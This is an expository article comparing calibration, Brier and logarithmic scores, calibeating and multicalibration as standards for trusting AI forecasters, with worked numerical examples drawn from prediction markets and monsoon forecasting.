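# Calibration versus unexploitability as standards for trusting AI forecasters

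## Probability forecasts, and what it means to exploit one

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event whose outcome is not yet known. For example, it might give a probability of 0.7, or 70%, that the rains reach a district by 20 June or that a party wins an election. An AI forecaster is an AI system that produces such forecasts. Anyone who acts on them needs a reason to trust them, and a single outcome rarely provides one, because a 70% forecast can be right even if the event doesn't happen.

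Calibration and unexploitability are two standards for judging a forecaster over many questions. A forecaster is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance happen. It is unexploitable if nobody could make money by betting against it at prices set by its probabilities. The two standards overlap a good deal, and where they differ, the difficulty is usually in deciding who counts as a possible bettor.

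### What AI forecasters are and who uses them

For questions about politics, business and current affairs, an AI forecaster is usually a language model combined with a research program. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post for Thinking Machines by the forecasting start-up Mantic, reports that the best tournament results have come from an off-the-shelf model plus information-gathering built for forecasting. For the essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Scott Alexander asked one such system, from the company FutureSearch, how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three subsidiary agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes it returned 7%, with 212 sources, for $8. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record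 at this kind of question) said 5–10%, depending on how the question was interpreted. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the outcome will not be known until 2040, and it will be a single yes or no.

Investors are among the most eager users of AI forecasters. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the hedge fund Bridgewater that searches the news, uses a supervising agent to reconcile conflicting forecasts of the same event, and then statistically corrects for the habitual biases of language models. One start-up founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a US exchange for contracts on events. That is less surprising now than a year or two ago, since AI forecasters match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, according to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026).

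Farmers use a different kind of AI forecaster, built on weather models. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted 38 million farmers forecasts of when the monsoon would start locally, up to four weeks ahead. According to the University of Chicago's *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change*, researchers combined two AI models, one from Google and one from the European weather centre ECMWF, with more than a century of Indian rainfall records, and turned the resulting probabilities into messages. The rains reached the south early that year and then stalled for almost three weeks, a pause the forecast had predicted. One farmer in Madhya Pradesh switched to more lucrative crops because of the forecast. Agri Times' *Government pilots AI-based local monsoon forecasting to aid Kharif sowing* reports that 31% to 52% of farmers adjusted their planting. Each of them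 had only one season and one forecast to act on, while the researchers who chose the models had tested them on nearly 60 past monsoons.

### Calibration, the Brier score and the forecast as a price

Derr and Williamson (2024), in *Four Facets of Forecast Felicity*, define calibration for any group of questions one cares to name. Write P for the forecast on a question, and y for its outcome: 1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not. The forecasts are calibrated on a group S, within a tolerance α, when

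|average of y over S − average of P over S| ≤ α.

Each group usually consists of all the questions that share a forecast, such as those at 70% or those at 20%. The definition also allows other groups, and the choice of which to add matters a great deal.

A forecaster can be calibrated without telling likely events from unlikely ones. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster that gives 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, partly accounts for this. It is the average of (P − y)² over all questions, where P is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and a forecaster that answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.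 The score also gives forecasters no reason to misreport their probabilities. If an event's real probability is q, a forecast of P has an expected score of q(1 − q) + (P − q)², which is smallest when P equals q. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

The betting standard starts from a contract that pays 1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Exchanges sell these contracts for real money. According to *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026), contracts on the US presidential election traded near 62 cents on the evening of 5 November 2024, and news coverage often treats such a price as a probability. Conversely, one can treat a forecast as a price at which a bettor may buy or sell. At 0.70, a buyer gains 0.30 if the event happens and loses 0.70 if it does not, and a seller has the opposite result. If 70% is the right probability, the buyer's expected gain is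 0.7 × 0.30 − 0.3 × 0.70, which is zero, and so is the seller's.

If a forecaster's probabilities are right, nobody should expect to gain by betting at them, so a bettor who keeps gaining is evidence that they are wrong. Derr and Williamson turn this into a game. A forecaster announces a probability, a gambler may then place any bet whose expected value to the gambler, under that probability, is zero or less, and nature reveals the outcome. Forecasts are adequate when they are "not-gameable", meaning that the gambler cannot make a profit. The gambler is usually imaginary (FutureSearch, for example, does not offer to sell contracts on the common cold at seven cents) and pays no fees.

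A bettor who buys one contract on every question in a group gains y − P on each, so the average profit per contract is the group's average outcome minus its average forecast. This is the calibration error on the group, up to sign.

### Three kinds of profit

People call a forecaster "exploitable" for three quite different failings, and it pays to keep a separate name for each.

A forecaster is exploitable *by contradiction* when its forecasts are inconsistent with one another. Suppose it gives 60% that a bill passes this year and 50% that the bill does not. A bettor can sell it a contract on each outcome at those prices, where each contract pays 1 if its outcome occurs. The bettor collects 1.10, pays out 1 whether or not the bill passes, and keeps 0.10 without needing to know anything about legislatures. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Consistency guarantees little else,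 though. A forecaster that gives 99% for rain and 1% for no rain every day in a desert is useless, even though no one can make a Dutch book against it.

In exploitation *by pattern*, a bettor who knows no more than the forecaster notices a pattern the forecaster has failed to use, such as its probabilities being too low on one topic or too high on questions with distant deadlines. The bettor can lose on any given question and profits only on average. The questions must form an identifiable subset, meaning that the bettor can pick them out before the outcomes are known. Without that condition, almost any forecaster would count as exploitable, because anyone could select the questions that resolved "yes" after the fact and show that betting on them would have made a profit.

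A bettor can also exploit a forecaster *by information*, that is, by knowing something the forecaster doesn't. A bettor who has seen an unpublished poll will beat a forecaster that has not, even one that made perfect use of the public evidence. Someone who already knows the answer can profit from every forecast strictly between 0 and 1. Unexploitability in this sense is therefore hopeless as an absolute standard, and it makes sense only against a named rival with named sources. A large stake doesn't prove that the bettor knows something. Le found that on Kalshi's political contracts the prices of larger trades were further from the observed frequencies, whereas in standard models of markets large trades carry private information and improve prices. Le offers no causal explanation.

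Pattern and information are harder to tell apart when the forecaster can search the web. If a bettor wins because of a public report that the forecaster's search missed, the forecaster is arguably at fault, but it made its forecast without the report. Here the report counts as information, and "pattern" covers only what the forecaster had in front of it. Profit alone doesn't show which kind of advantage a bettor has found. The founder with $2 million from Kalshi may have had a system that spotted regular errors in the prices, or one that read more than the other traders. Alexander's explanation, that such systems work through hundreds of markets a week without tiring, is consistent with both possibilities.

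The tests in the coming sections differ mainly in what they let the bettor use.

| Test | What the bettor may use | Kind of exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | The forecast probability alone | Pattern |
| Brier score | No bettor; the score measures average error | None directly: a rival's lower score may come from pattern or from information |
| Multicalibration (calibration within every subset of a named collection) | The forecast, and which of those subsets a question belongs to | Pattern |
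| Outcome indistinguishability (no test in a named class can tell real outcomes from outcomes drawn at the forecast probabilities) | Whatever the tests in the class can compute | Pattern |
| Betting tests (a bettor's running capital serves as evidence) | Whatever the betting rule takes in | Pattern, or information if the bettor has outside sources |
| Consistency checks | The forecasts on related questions | Contradiction |
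| Comparison with market prices | Whatever the traders know | Pattern and information, mixed |

### A thousand questions at 70%

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% probability to each of 1,000 events, and 700 of them happen. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because the events happened as often as it predicted. A bettor who sees only the forecasts cannot profit from them. If a contract priced at $0.70 pays $1 when its event happens, buying one on every event costs $700 and pays $700.

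Suppose 500 of the questions concern topic A and 500 concern topic B, and anyone can tell the topic from the question. The event happens for 450 of the A questions (90%) and 250 of the B questions (50%). A bettor buys one contract on every A question and sells one on every B question, all at 0.70.

| | Questions | Events that happen | Bettor's trade at 0.70 | Bettor pays | Bettor receives | Gain |
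|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic A | 500 | 450 | Buys one contract on each | 350 | 450 | 100 |
| Topic B | 500 | 250 | Sells one contract on each | 250 | 350 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 | | 600 | 800 | 200 |

The forecaster's errors on the two topics cancel in the overall count, but the bettor profits from both. This is exploitation by pattern, because the bettor relies only on each question's topic, not on contradictions between the forecasts or private information.

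Luck is a very unlikely explanation for the split if the events were independent. If each A event had a 70% chance, about 350 of the 500 should happen, give or take 10 or so, and 450 would be practically impossible. But if all the A questions depended on one election, a single upset could have changed most of the outcomes together, and 450 successes would be closer to one piece of evidence than to 500. The bettor must also have had the topics in mind beforehand, or have learned the pattern from earlier questions and found that it lasted.

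The forecaster's calibration also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose it still says 70% every time, but now gets 800 questions on A and 200 on B. If the events still happen 90% of the time on A and 50% of the time on B, there will be 720 and 100 of them, or 820 in all. The same forecaster that was perfectly calibrated before is now 12 points too low.

Real prices show the same structure. Le examined 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and a second exchange, Polymarket. On Kalshi, events priced at 75 cents happened about 89% of the time in politics and 69% of the time in weather. Le estimates that about half the raw variation across topics, time horizons and trade sizes comes from estimation error, but political prices tend to be too close to 50% on both exchanges. *The knowability of the future*, a study of roughly a million contracts on four platforms, found market probabilities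 highly calibrated "despite systematic biases". The two findings can both be true because, as Le points out, pooling the topics can hide large differences between them.

The hidden split may not matter much to someone who relies on the forecaster across all 1,000 questions. Suppose each question belongs to a different manager, who must decide whether to pay 20 for a backup plan that saves 100 if the event fails to happen. A forecast of 70% means a 30% chance of failure and an expected saving of 30, so all the managers pay. Together they spend 20,000 and save 30,000, and the net gain of 10,000 is exactly what the forecasts implied. But the managers on topic A spend 10,000 to save 5,000, while those on topic B spend 10,000 to save 25,000.

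A manager on topic A who knew the record by topic would read 70% as 90% and keep the money. Even 90% may be the wrong reading, because the question also belongs to other groups. It may have a distant deadline or concern a small country, and topic A questions of that sort may come true only 60% of the time. Alexander faced a loose version of this problem after asking two AI forecasters about a US-China treaty to slow down AI. They gave 1% and 2.2%. Alexander set the numbers aside because the question fell outside the kind these systems are probably good at, but conceded that this was "a bad look". Someone with a single forecast of 70% on topic A must likewise decide which group of past questions should determine what that 70% means, and who gets to choose the group.

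## The Brier score and what an average hides

The Brier score averages the squared error over all questions, so an evaluator can use it without first choosing a group of them. It also gives forecasters a reason to be honest, which calibration alone does not. But forecasters with quite different faults can have the same average, and that average gives far more weight to errors on some users' questions than on others'.

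### Why calibration error is not a proper score

If an event has probability q and the forecast is P, the expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (P − q)². The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero only when P equals q, so the score is proper.

Two forecasters can have the same calibration error even when one is more accurate. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) imagine a place where it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on odd days and 0% on even days, while another gives 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has 0.25.

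An honest expert can have a higher measured calibration error than an ignorant forecaster. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. An expert who knows and reports every probability will almost never give the same number twice. Each forecast is then its own group, with an observed frequency of either 0 or 1, so the measured error is at least 1/3. A forecaster who always answers 50% has an error of about 0.01 over 1,000 questions. One who always answers 51% is slightly miscalibrated but also has a lower error than the expert.

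Evaluators usually put similar forecasts into the same bin, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Replacing every forecast with the forecaster's average forecast never increases the error on any of the earlier calibration measures that Hartline and colleagues examined, whatever the outcomes. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues had found a similar problem when outcomes arrive one at a time, in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024).

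Hartline and colleagues' measure splits the forecasts into two groups at a point between 0 and 1, adds up the differences between forecast and outcome in each group, and squares the two sums. It then averages the result over all possible split points. Honest forecasts minimize the expected error, which is the forecaster's real bias plus a noise term that no choice of forecasts can change. Even this measure tends to zero for a calibrated forecaster who knows only the base rate (the overall frequency of the event), because it measures only calibration.

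### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts, which separate calibration from knowledge. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the algebra. Group the questions by forecast, and let w be the share of questions in a group, P their forecast and q the frequency with which their events happened. The average score within the group is

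q(1 − P)² + (1 − q)P² = (P − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is the squared calibration error. The second is the variance of the outcomes within the group, which stays the same whatever number the forecaster attaches to it. Now let ȳ be the frequency of the event over all questions. The variance within the groups is the total variance minus the variance between them:

Σ w q(1 − q) = ȳ(1 − ȳ) − Σ w(q − ȳ)².

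Averaging the group scores therefore gives

Brier score = Σ w(P − q)² − Σ w(q − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ).

The three terms are called reliability, resolution and uncertainty, in that order. Despite its name, the reliability term is better when it is low. Resolution is higher when the forecaster sorts questions into groups whose frequencies differ widely. Uncertainty depends only on the events and equals the score of a forecaster who always gives ȳ. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) points out that a forecaster beats that constant forecast only if its resolution exceeds its reliability term.

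The table applies this to the earlier example of 1,000 questions, in which 90% of the events on topic A happen and 50% of those on topic B do.

| Forecaster | Forecast on A | Forecast on B | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Right on each topic | 90% | 50% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Too low | 70% | 30% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
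| Topics reversed | 50% | 90% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.33 |

The constant forecaster and the one that is too low both score 0.21. A user who has seen the record can repair the second by adding 20 points to every forecast, but can't repair the first this way because its forecasts don't vary with the topic. The last row shows that resolution is of little use to someone who takes the forecasts at face value. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) describes the extreme case, a forecaster that is always exactly wrong, which has the highest possible resolution and a reliability term of 1.

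The uncertainty term makes it risky to compare scores from different sets of questions. *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026), a study of how new words spread, reports a Brier score of 0.067 in one experiment and 0.115 in another. Because the base rates differed, the raw comparison overstated how much calibration had deteriorated and understated the loss of information. The study also notes that if an evaluator bins continuous forecasts, the three terms may not add up exactly to the original score.

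Even within one question set, averaging over easy and hard questions can hide differences in skill. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about rare events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster that gives the base rate for every question scores about 0.149. One that foresees every rare event perfectly, but knows nothing about the coin tosses, improves this only to 0.125. Another could get the same score with no insight into the rare events, by sorting the coin-toss questions into groups that come true 72% and 28% of the time.

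At least for language models, calibration and the ability to tell outcomes apart often improve together. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) decomposed the scores of several models and found that those with better scores tended to do better on both components. Ranking models by a single score therefore hides less than it otherwise might, though the caution about base rates still applies to Brier scores on public benchmarks such as ForecastBench.

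### Calibeating

A rival looking back over the record of the forecaster that was too low could change each 70% to 90% and each 30% to 50%. This would eliminate the reliability term and lower the score from 0.21 to 0.17. Foster and Hart call this "calibeating", which means beating a forecaster's Brier score by at least the size of its calibration error. It is easy in hindsight, but they showed that a rival can also do it as the questions arrive, with an error that shrinks over time.

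The rival waits for the forecaster to announce a number, then announces the share of events that happened on earlier questions where the forecaster gave the same number. If the forecaster has said 70% on 40 earlier questions and 36 of the events happened, the rival says 90%. The first time a number appears, the rival can say anything. The rival needs no knowledge of the subject, and the guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary.

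The procedure works because using a running average costs little more than knowing the final average from the start. Write x₁, x₂, …, xₙ for the outcomes of the questions with a given forecast, and x̄ᵢ for the average of the first i. Foster and Hart's proof rests on the identity

Σ (xᵢ − x̄ₙ)² = Σ (1 − 1/i)(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ₋₁)².

The left side is the total squared error of someone who knew the final average all along. The right side is the rival's total squared error, with the squared error on question i multiplied by 1 − 1/i. Question i therefore adds at most 1/i to the rival's disadvantage, so the total disadvantage is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is no more than ln n + 1.

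If the forecaster uses N different numbers over t questions, the rival's score exceeds the hindsight score by at most (N/t)(ln(t/N) + 1). With two numbers and 1,000 questions, this bound is 0.014, so the rival is certain to score below 0.185, against the forecaster's 0.21. If the forecaster uses all 101 whole percentages, the bound is 0.33, which is too large to be useful, and it takes 100,000 questions to reduce it to 0.008. These are worst cases, and with an ordinary sequence of outcomes the rival would usually exceed the hindsight score by much less.

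A bettor can profit from the same correction. Buying 0.2 of a contract on every question whose forecast is 0.2 too low earns an average of 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, per question, which equals the reliability term.

But calibeating can't supply knowledge that the forecaster lacks. Against the constant forecaster, the rival would learn to forecast about 70% every time and gain nothing, even though a bettor who knows the topics makes 0.20 per contract. Foster and Hart call the part of the score that calibeating does not remove, uncertainty minus resolution, "refinement", and treat a low value as the mark of expertise. The rival also needs feedback, so it has no averages to copy if most of the questions will not resolve until 2040.

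To beat several forecasters, the rival can group questions by the combination of numbers those forecasters give. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) extends the method to any proper scoring rule by running a separate learning algorithm for each number the forecaster uses.

### Whose mistakes the score counts

Most people use a forecast to decide whether to do something, and a small change in it matters to them only if it changes the decision. The managers in the earlier example, whose backup plan costs 20 and saves 100, should pay for it when the probability of failure is above 20%. Their decision stays the same if the forecast drops from 30% to 25%, but changes if it drops from 21% to 19%.

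Let θ be a user's threshold, and let P now be the forecast probability of the event the user wants to guard against. The user acts if P is above θ. A user who acts needlessly loses θ, and one who fails to act when the event happens loses 1 − θ. For the managers these losses are 0.2 and 0.8, in units of 100. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, compared forecasters with a method that covers all such two-way decisions and all proper scoring rules. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) explain in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* that, apart from some technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule is a weighted average of the losses of users with different thresholds, and that the rules differ only in the weights.

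The Brier score gives every threshold from 0 to 1 the same weight. If the event does not happen, users with thresholds below P have acted needlessly, and their losses add up to ∫₀ᴾ θ dθ = P²/2. If it does happen, users with thresholds above P have failed to act, and their losses add up to (1 − P)²/2. Doubling each total gives the Brier score for that outcome.

*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) uses an example to show how much the weights can matter. Five out of ten events happen. The first forecaster gives 20% to five events, of which one happens, and 80% to the other five, of which four happen. The second is certain about four events and right each time, but gives 50% to the other six, of which three happen. Both are perfectly calibrated. The second has the better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.16, but the first does slightly better on the spherical score, another proper rule.

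Users with different thresholds would also disagree about which forecaster is better. Someone with a threshold of 50% loses 0.10 per question by following the first forecaster and 0.15 by following the second. At a threshold of 10%, the losses are 0.05 and 0.03. The first forecaster is better for everyone with a threshold between one third and two thirds, and the second is better for everyone else. Ranking the two by Brier score gives all these users equal weight.

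Real users' thresholds are rarely spread so evenly. In 2017, Assel and colleagues criticised the Brier score for counting thresholds that no doctor would consider. A doctor deciding on a biopsy might act at a risk of 5% or 20%, but would hardly wait for 90%. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) accept this criticism in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* and propose a version of the score that averages only over a plausible range of thresholds. That seems better than the usual practice in machine learning. They surveyed 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024 and found that the most common measure at two of them was accuracy, the share of yes-or-no answers that are right. Using accuracy amounts to assuming that every user has a threshold of 50%.

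Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend Murphy curves, which plot the average loss at every threshold and so avoid choosing the weights. If one forecaster's curve is lower everywhere, that forecaster is better for every user and on every proper scoring rule. If the curves cross, the evaluator has to say who the forecasts are for. Training a forecaster on a single scoring rule raises the same problem in advance, because optimising for one rule cannot protect all possible users, as Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) prove in *U-Calibration*.

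### Rare events and the logarithmic score

Equal weights work badly for rare events. Suppose a disaster has a probability of one in a thousand and a forecaster puts it at one in a million. The expected Brier score is worse than for a forecast of the true probability by (0.001 − 0.000001)², or about 0.000001. A forecast of two in a thousand gets about the same penalty, although it is off by only a factor of two instead of a thousand.

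Suppose a precaution costs $1,000 and prevents a loss of $10 million, so it is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above one in 10,000. At the real probability of one in a thousand, skipping the precaution costs $10,000 on average. But a user who trusts the forecast of one in a million expects to lose only $10, and so skips it. The mistake barely affects the Brier score, because users with thresholds below one in a thousand make up only a thousandth of its total weight.

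The Brier score can even rank two forecasts in the wrong order. *The problem with the Brier score* compares forecasts of 0% and 25% for an event with a probability of 10%. The 0% forecast gets the better expected score because it is off by 10 percentage points and the other by 15, but it rules out something that happens one time in ten.

The logarithmic score is a proper rule that weighs such errors much more heavily. It is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so lower is again better. In the threshold representation, its weights are proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), so a threshold of 0.1% counts about 250 times as much as a threshold of 50%. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) explains that the Brier score depends on the absolute difference between forecasts and the logarithmic score on the relative difference.

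| Forecast when the real probability is 1 in 1,000 | Expected Brier penalty | Expected logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 in 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0003 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0059 |
| 0 | 0.000001 | Infinite |

The last row shows the main objection to the logarithmic score. A forecaster that gives a probability of zero to something that then happens can never recover, however good its other forecasts are. The economist Reinhard Selten thought it unacceptable to treat this as "an unforgivable sin". This happened in a comparison of solar flare forecasts that Dimitriadis and colleagues report. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193), but its logarithmic score was infinite, while Dublin's was 0.587. An evaluator can avoid infinite scores by capping all forecasts at 1% and 99%, but then forecasts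 of one in a thousand and one in a million score the same.

Neither score can reveal much about forecasts of rare events until some of those events happen. Over 1,000 independent questions with a real probability of one in a thousand, there is a 37% chance that no event occurs, and then the forecaster who said one in a million gets the better score on both rules. If exactly one event occurs, the logarithmic scores are 0.0138 for that forecaster and 0.0079 for the one who said one in a thousand, while the Brier scores still differ by only about 0.000001. The logarithmic score therefore penalizes the underestimate more clearly, but only after an event occurs. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends reporting at least the Brier score, calibration and the logarithmic score together.

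### What a good Brier score warrants

A Brier score is mainly useful for comparing forecasters on the same questions. If one forecaster scores 0.17 and another 0.21 on the 1,000 questions about topics A and B, the first has served users better on average, provided that the users' thresholds are spread evenly. The 0.04 gap is nearly eight times its standard error if the events are independent. With only 50 questions, it would be less than twice its standard error, and a cautious buyer would want more evidence.

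The score does not justify relying on any one forecast, or on forecasts for any one kind of question. Suppose 100 of the 500 questions on topic A have the distant deadlines mentioned earlier, and the event happens for 60 of those and for 390 of the other 400. The forecaster that gives 90% on topic A still has a reliability term of zero and a Brier score of 0.17. A rival that took the deadlines into account would lower the score only to 0.159, even though it would correct 100 of the forecasts from 90% to 60%.

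## Calibration on many overlapping subsets (multicalibration)

The forecaster that gives 90% to every question on topic A is calibrated on that topic, but it is 30 points too high on the questions with distant deadlines. An evaluator could check those questions separately, as well as questions about small countries or any other kind that might matter to a user. Under the standard called multicalibration, the evaluator names a collection of possibly overlapping subsets in advance, and the forecasts must be calibrated within every subset.

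Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017; conference version 2018) out of concern about discrimination. In their example, a lender gives every member of a disadvantaged community the same low probability of repaying a loan. That probability may be right for the community on average, but it hurts the members who are likely to repay and whom the lender could have identified from its own records. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues wanted to protect every subset that a reasonably simple rule can pick out from the data, such as one that combines four attributes.

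As before, only subsets that can be identified in advance count. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and a 20% chance on each of ten days in another. It then rains on eight of the days in the first city and two in the second. The forecaster gave the first city's sunny days a higher chance of rain than the second's, but did nothing wrong, because nobody could have told the sunny days from the wet ones in advance.

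### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Let C be the collection of subsets. As before, P is the forecast on a question and y is its outcome. The weaker requirement, multiaccuracy, is that the forecasts are right on average in each subset:

|average of y over S − average of P over S| ≤ α, for every S in C.

Multicalibration applies the same test at each forecast level. Write S_v for the questions in S whose forecast is v. Then

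|average of y over S_v − v| ≤ α, for every S in C and every forecast v.

To show how multiaccuracy differs from multicalibration, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use a subset in which every event has a 50% chance. For example, a forecaster might give heads a probability of 100% on 50 coin tosses and 0% on another 50. The average forecast is 50% and about half the coins land heads, so the forecaster is multiaccurate on this subset. But each forecast is off by 50 percentage points, and anyone who acted on a single one would be badly misled.

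The forecaster that gives 70% to all 1,000 questions fails even multiaccuracy if the collection includes topic A, where its forecasts are 20 points too low. The forecaster passes both multiaccuracy and multicalibration if the collection contains only the set of all questions.

Definitions also differ in how they treat small subsets. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues apply the tolerance to each subset's own averages, though they excuse a fraction α of its questions. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, use a common alternative that weights each gap by the share of all questions it affects:

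Σ_v (share of all questions that are in S_v) × |average of y over S_v − v| ≤ ε.

Forecasts on a subset containing 1% of the questions could be off by 50 percentage points and still add only 0.005 to this sum. Interpreting a reported multicalibration error below 0.01 therefore requires knowing which definition the evaluator used.

### The correction algorithm

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also gave an algorithm that makes any forecaster multicalibrated, given enough questions with known outcomes. In outline:

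1. Divide each subset in the collection by forecast level, using narrow bands such as 68–72%.
2. In every band with enough questions to judge, subtract the average forecast from the average outcome. If no gap is larger than the tolerance, stop.
3. Otherwise, add the gap to every forecast in one offending band, cut off anything below 0 or above 1, and go back to step 1.

Because the subsets overlap, a correction in one can spoil the calibration of another, but a proof based on the Brier score shows that the process eventually ends.

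Take a band that holds a share m of all questions, and let a be the gap between its average real probability and its average forecast. Write q for the real probability of each event. Before the correction, the part of the expected Brier score that the forecaster controls is the average of (q − P)². Afterwards it is the average of (q − P − a)². Within the band, the difference between the two is

2a × (average of q − P) − a² = 2a² − a² = a².

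The correction therefore lowers the expected Brier score over all questions by m × a². Limiting the corrected forecasts to the range from 0 to 1 can lower the score further but cannot raise it, because true probabilities lie in that range. In practice, the algorithm has to estimate the gap from outcomes. If the estimate is b, the reduction is m(a² − (a − b)²), which is positive as long as the estimate is off by less than the size of the gap.

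The Brier score cannot fall below zero, so the corrections must run out. With a tolerance of 0.05 and a rule to ignore bands with fewer than 10% of the questions, each correction removes at least 0.1 × 0.05² = 0.00025. A forecaster that starts at 0.21 then needs at most 840 corrections. If the algorithm also considers bands with only 1% of the questions, the limit is 8,400. (The simpler version for multiaccuracy comes from a 2009 result in complexity theory, as Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge.)

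In the running example, two corrections are enough for topics A and B. The table then adds a third subset, the 100 topic A questions with distant deadlines.

| Correction | Questions | Forecast before | Forecast after | Reduction in Brier score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 70% | | | 0.21 |
| Topic A | 500 | 70% | 90% | 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Topic B | 500 | 70% | 50% | 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02 | 0.17 |
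| Topic A, distant deadline | 100 | 90% | 60% | 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.009 | 0.161 |
| Topic A, forecasts still at 90% | 400 | 90% | 97.5% | 0.4 × 0.075² = 0.002 | 0.159 |

The last row shows why the algorithm has to recheck subsets that have already passed. Topic A was calibrated at 90% after the first correction. Once the distant-deadline questions moved to 60%, the forecasts for the 400 questions still at 90% were 7.5 points too low, because 390 of those events happen. With a tolerance of 0.1 instead of 0.05, the algorithm would have left that error in place.

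As with calibeating, a bettor who trades on the same correction earns an average profit equal to the reduction in the score. Once the algorithm stops, a bettor who knows only the forecasts and the subsets can earn at most the tolerance per contract in any band that meets the minimum size.

To forecast a new question, the algorithm must repeat its corrections. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes a simple method: save the corrections as a list and apply them in order. This makes the corrected forecaster more complicated than the original. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) treats this as a tradeoff between added complexity and lower squared error. The worst-case guarantee is weaker, because grouping the forecasts into bands loses some detail. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove only that the result is less than 6α worse than the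 original model, where α is the tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.01, that bound is 0.06, which is more than the total gain from the first two corrections.

### The cost in data and computing

The main requirement is data. An evaluator needs about 400 resolved questions in a band near 50% to detect a 5-point gap, since the gap is then twice its standard error. If the smallest subset has 5% of the questions and its forecasts are spread evenly over ten bands, each of those bands holds 0.5% of the total, so the evaluator needs 80,000 resolved questions overall. If the evaluator has only 1,000 resolved questions, a band must hold 40% of them to reach 400.

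A forecaster can be tested on many more subsets without a proportional increase in data. Testing more bands produces more false alarms, since about one in twenty perfectly calibrated bands will look wrong by at least two standard errors. But the extra data needed to guard against these false alarms grows only with the logarithm of the number of subsets, which doubles when the number of subsets rises from 100 to 10,000.

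A tighter tolerance requires much more data. Under the share-weighted definition, Globus-Harris and Livni Navon estimate that standard correction algorithms need about 1/ε⁴ questions or more, so halving the tolerance takes 16 times as many. The best possible rate is about 1/ε³, or 8 times as many. The requirement is high partly because the bands depend on the forecasts, which change with every correction. The algorithm therefore keeps running new checks on the same data, and may start to correct noise.

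Until 2026, the methods known to reach the best rate produced randomised forecasts, so two identical questions could get different probabilities, which makes a forecaster hard to audit and rather hard to trust. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, show why a forecaster cannot simply make its random choices once and keep them. In their example, there are two equally common kinds of question, one that always resolves "no" and one that always resolves "yes". The forecaster gives the first kind 1/3 two times in three and 2/3 otherwise, and does the reverse for the second kind. Exactly a third of the events given 1/3 happen, and two thirds of those given 2/3, so the forecaster is calibrated. But if it always uses the same one of those two numbers for each kind, its calibration error is at least 1/6.

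The solution depends on how often a question recurs. For common questions, the algorithm can estimate the outcome's approximate frequency from the data and restrict the random forecasts to a narrow range around it. For rare questions the range can be wide, because committing to a single forecast does little harm overall. The resulting forecaster always gives the same answer to the same question and needs only about 1/ε³ examples for a tolerance of ε. The best earlier guarantee for such forecasters required about 1/ε⁶, so halving the tolerance took 64 times as much data.

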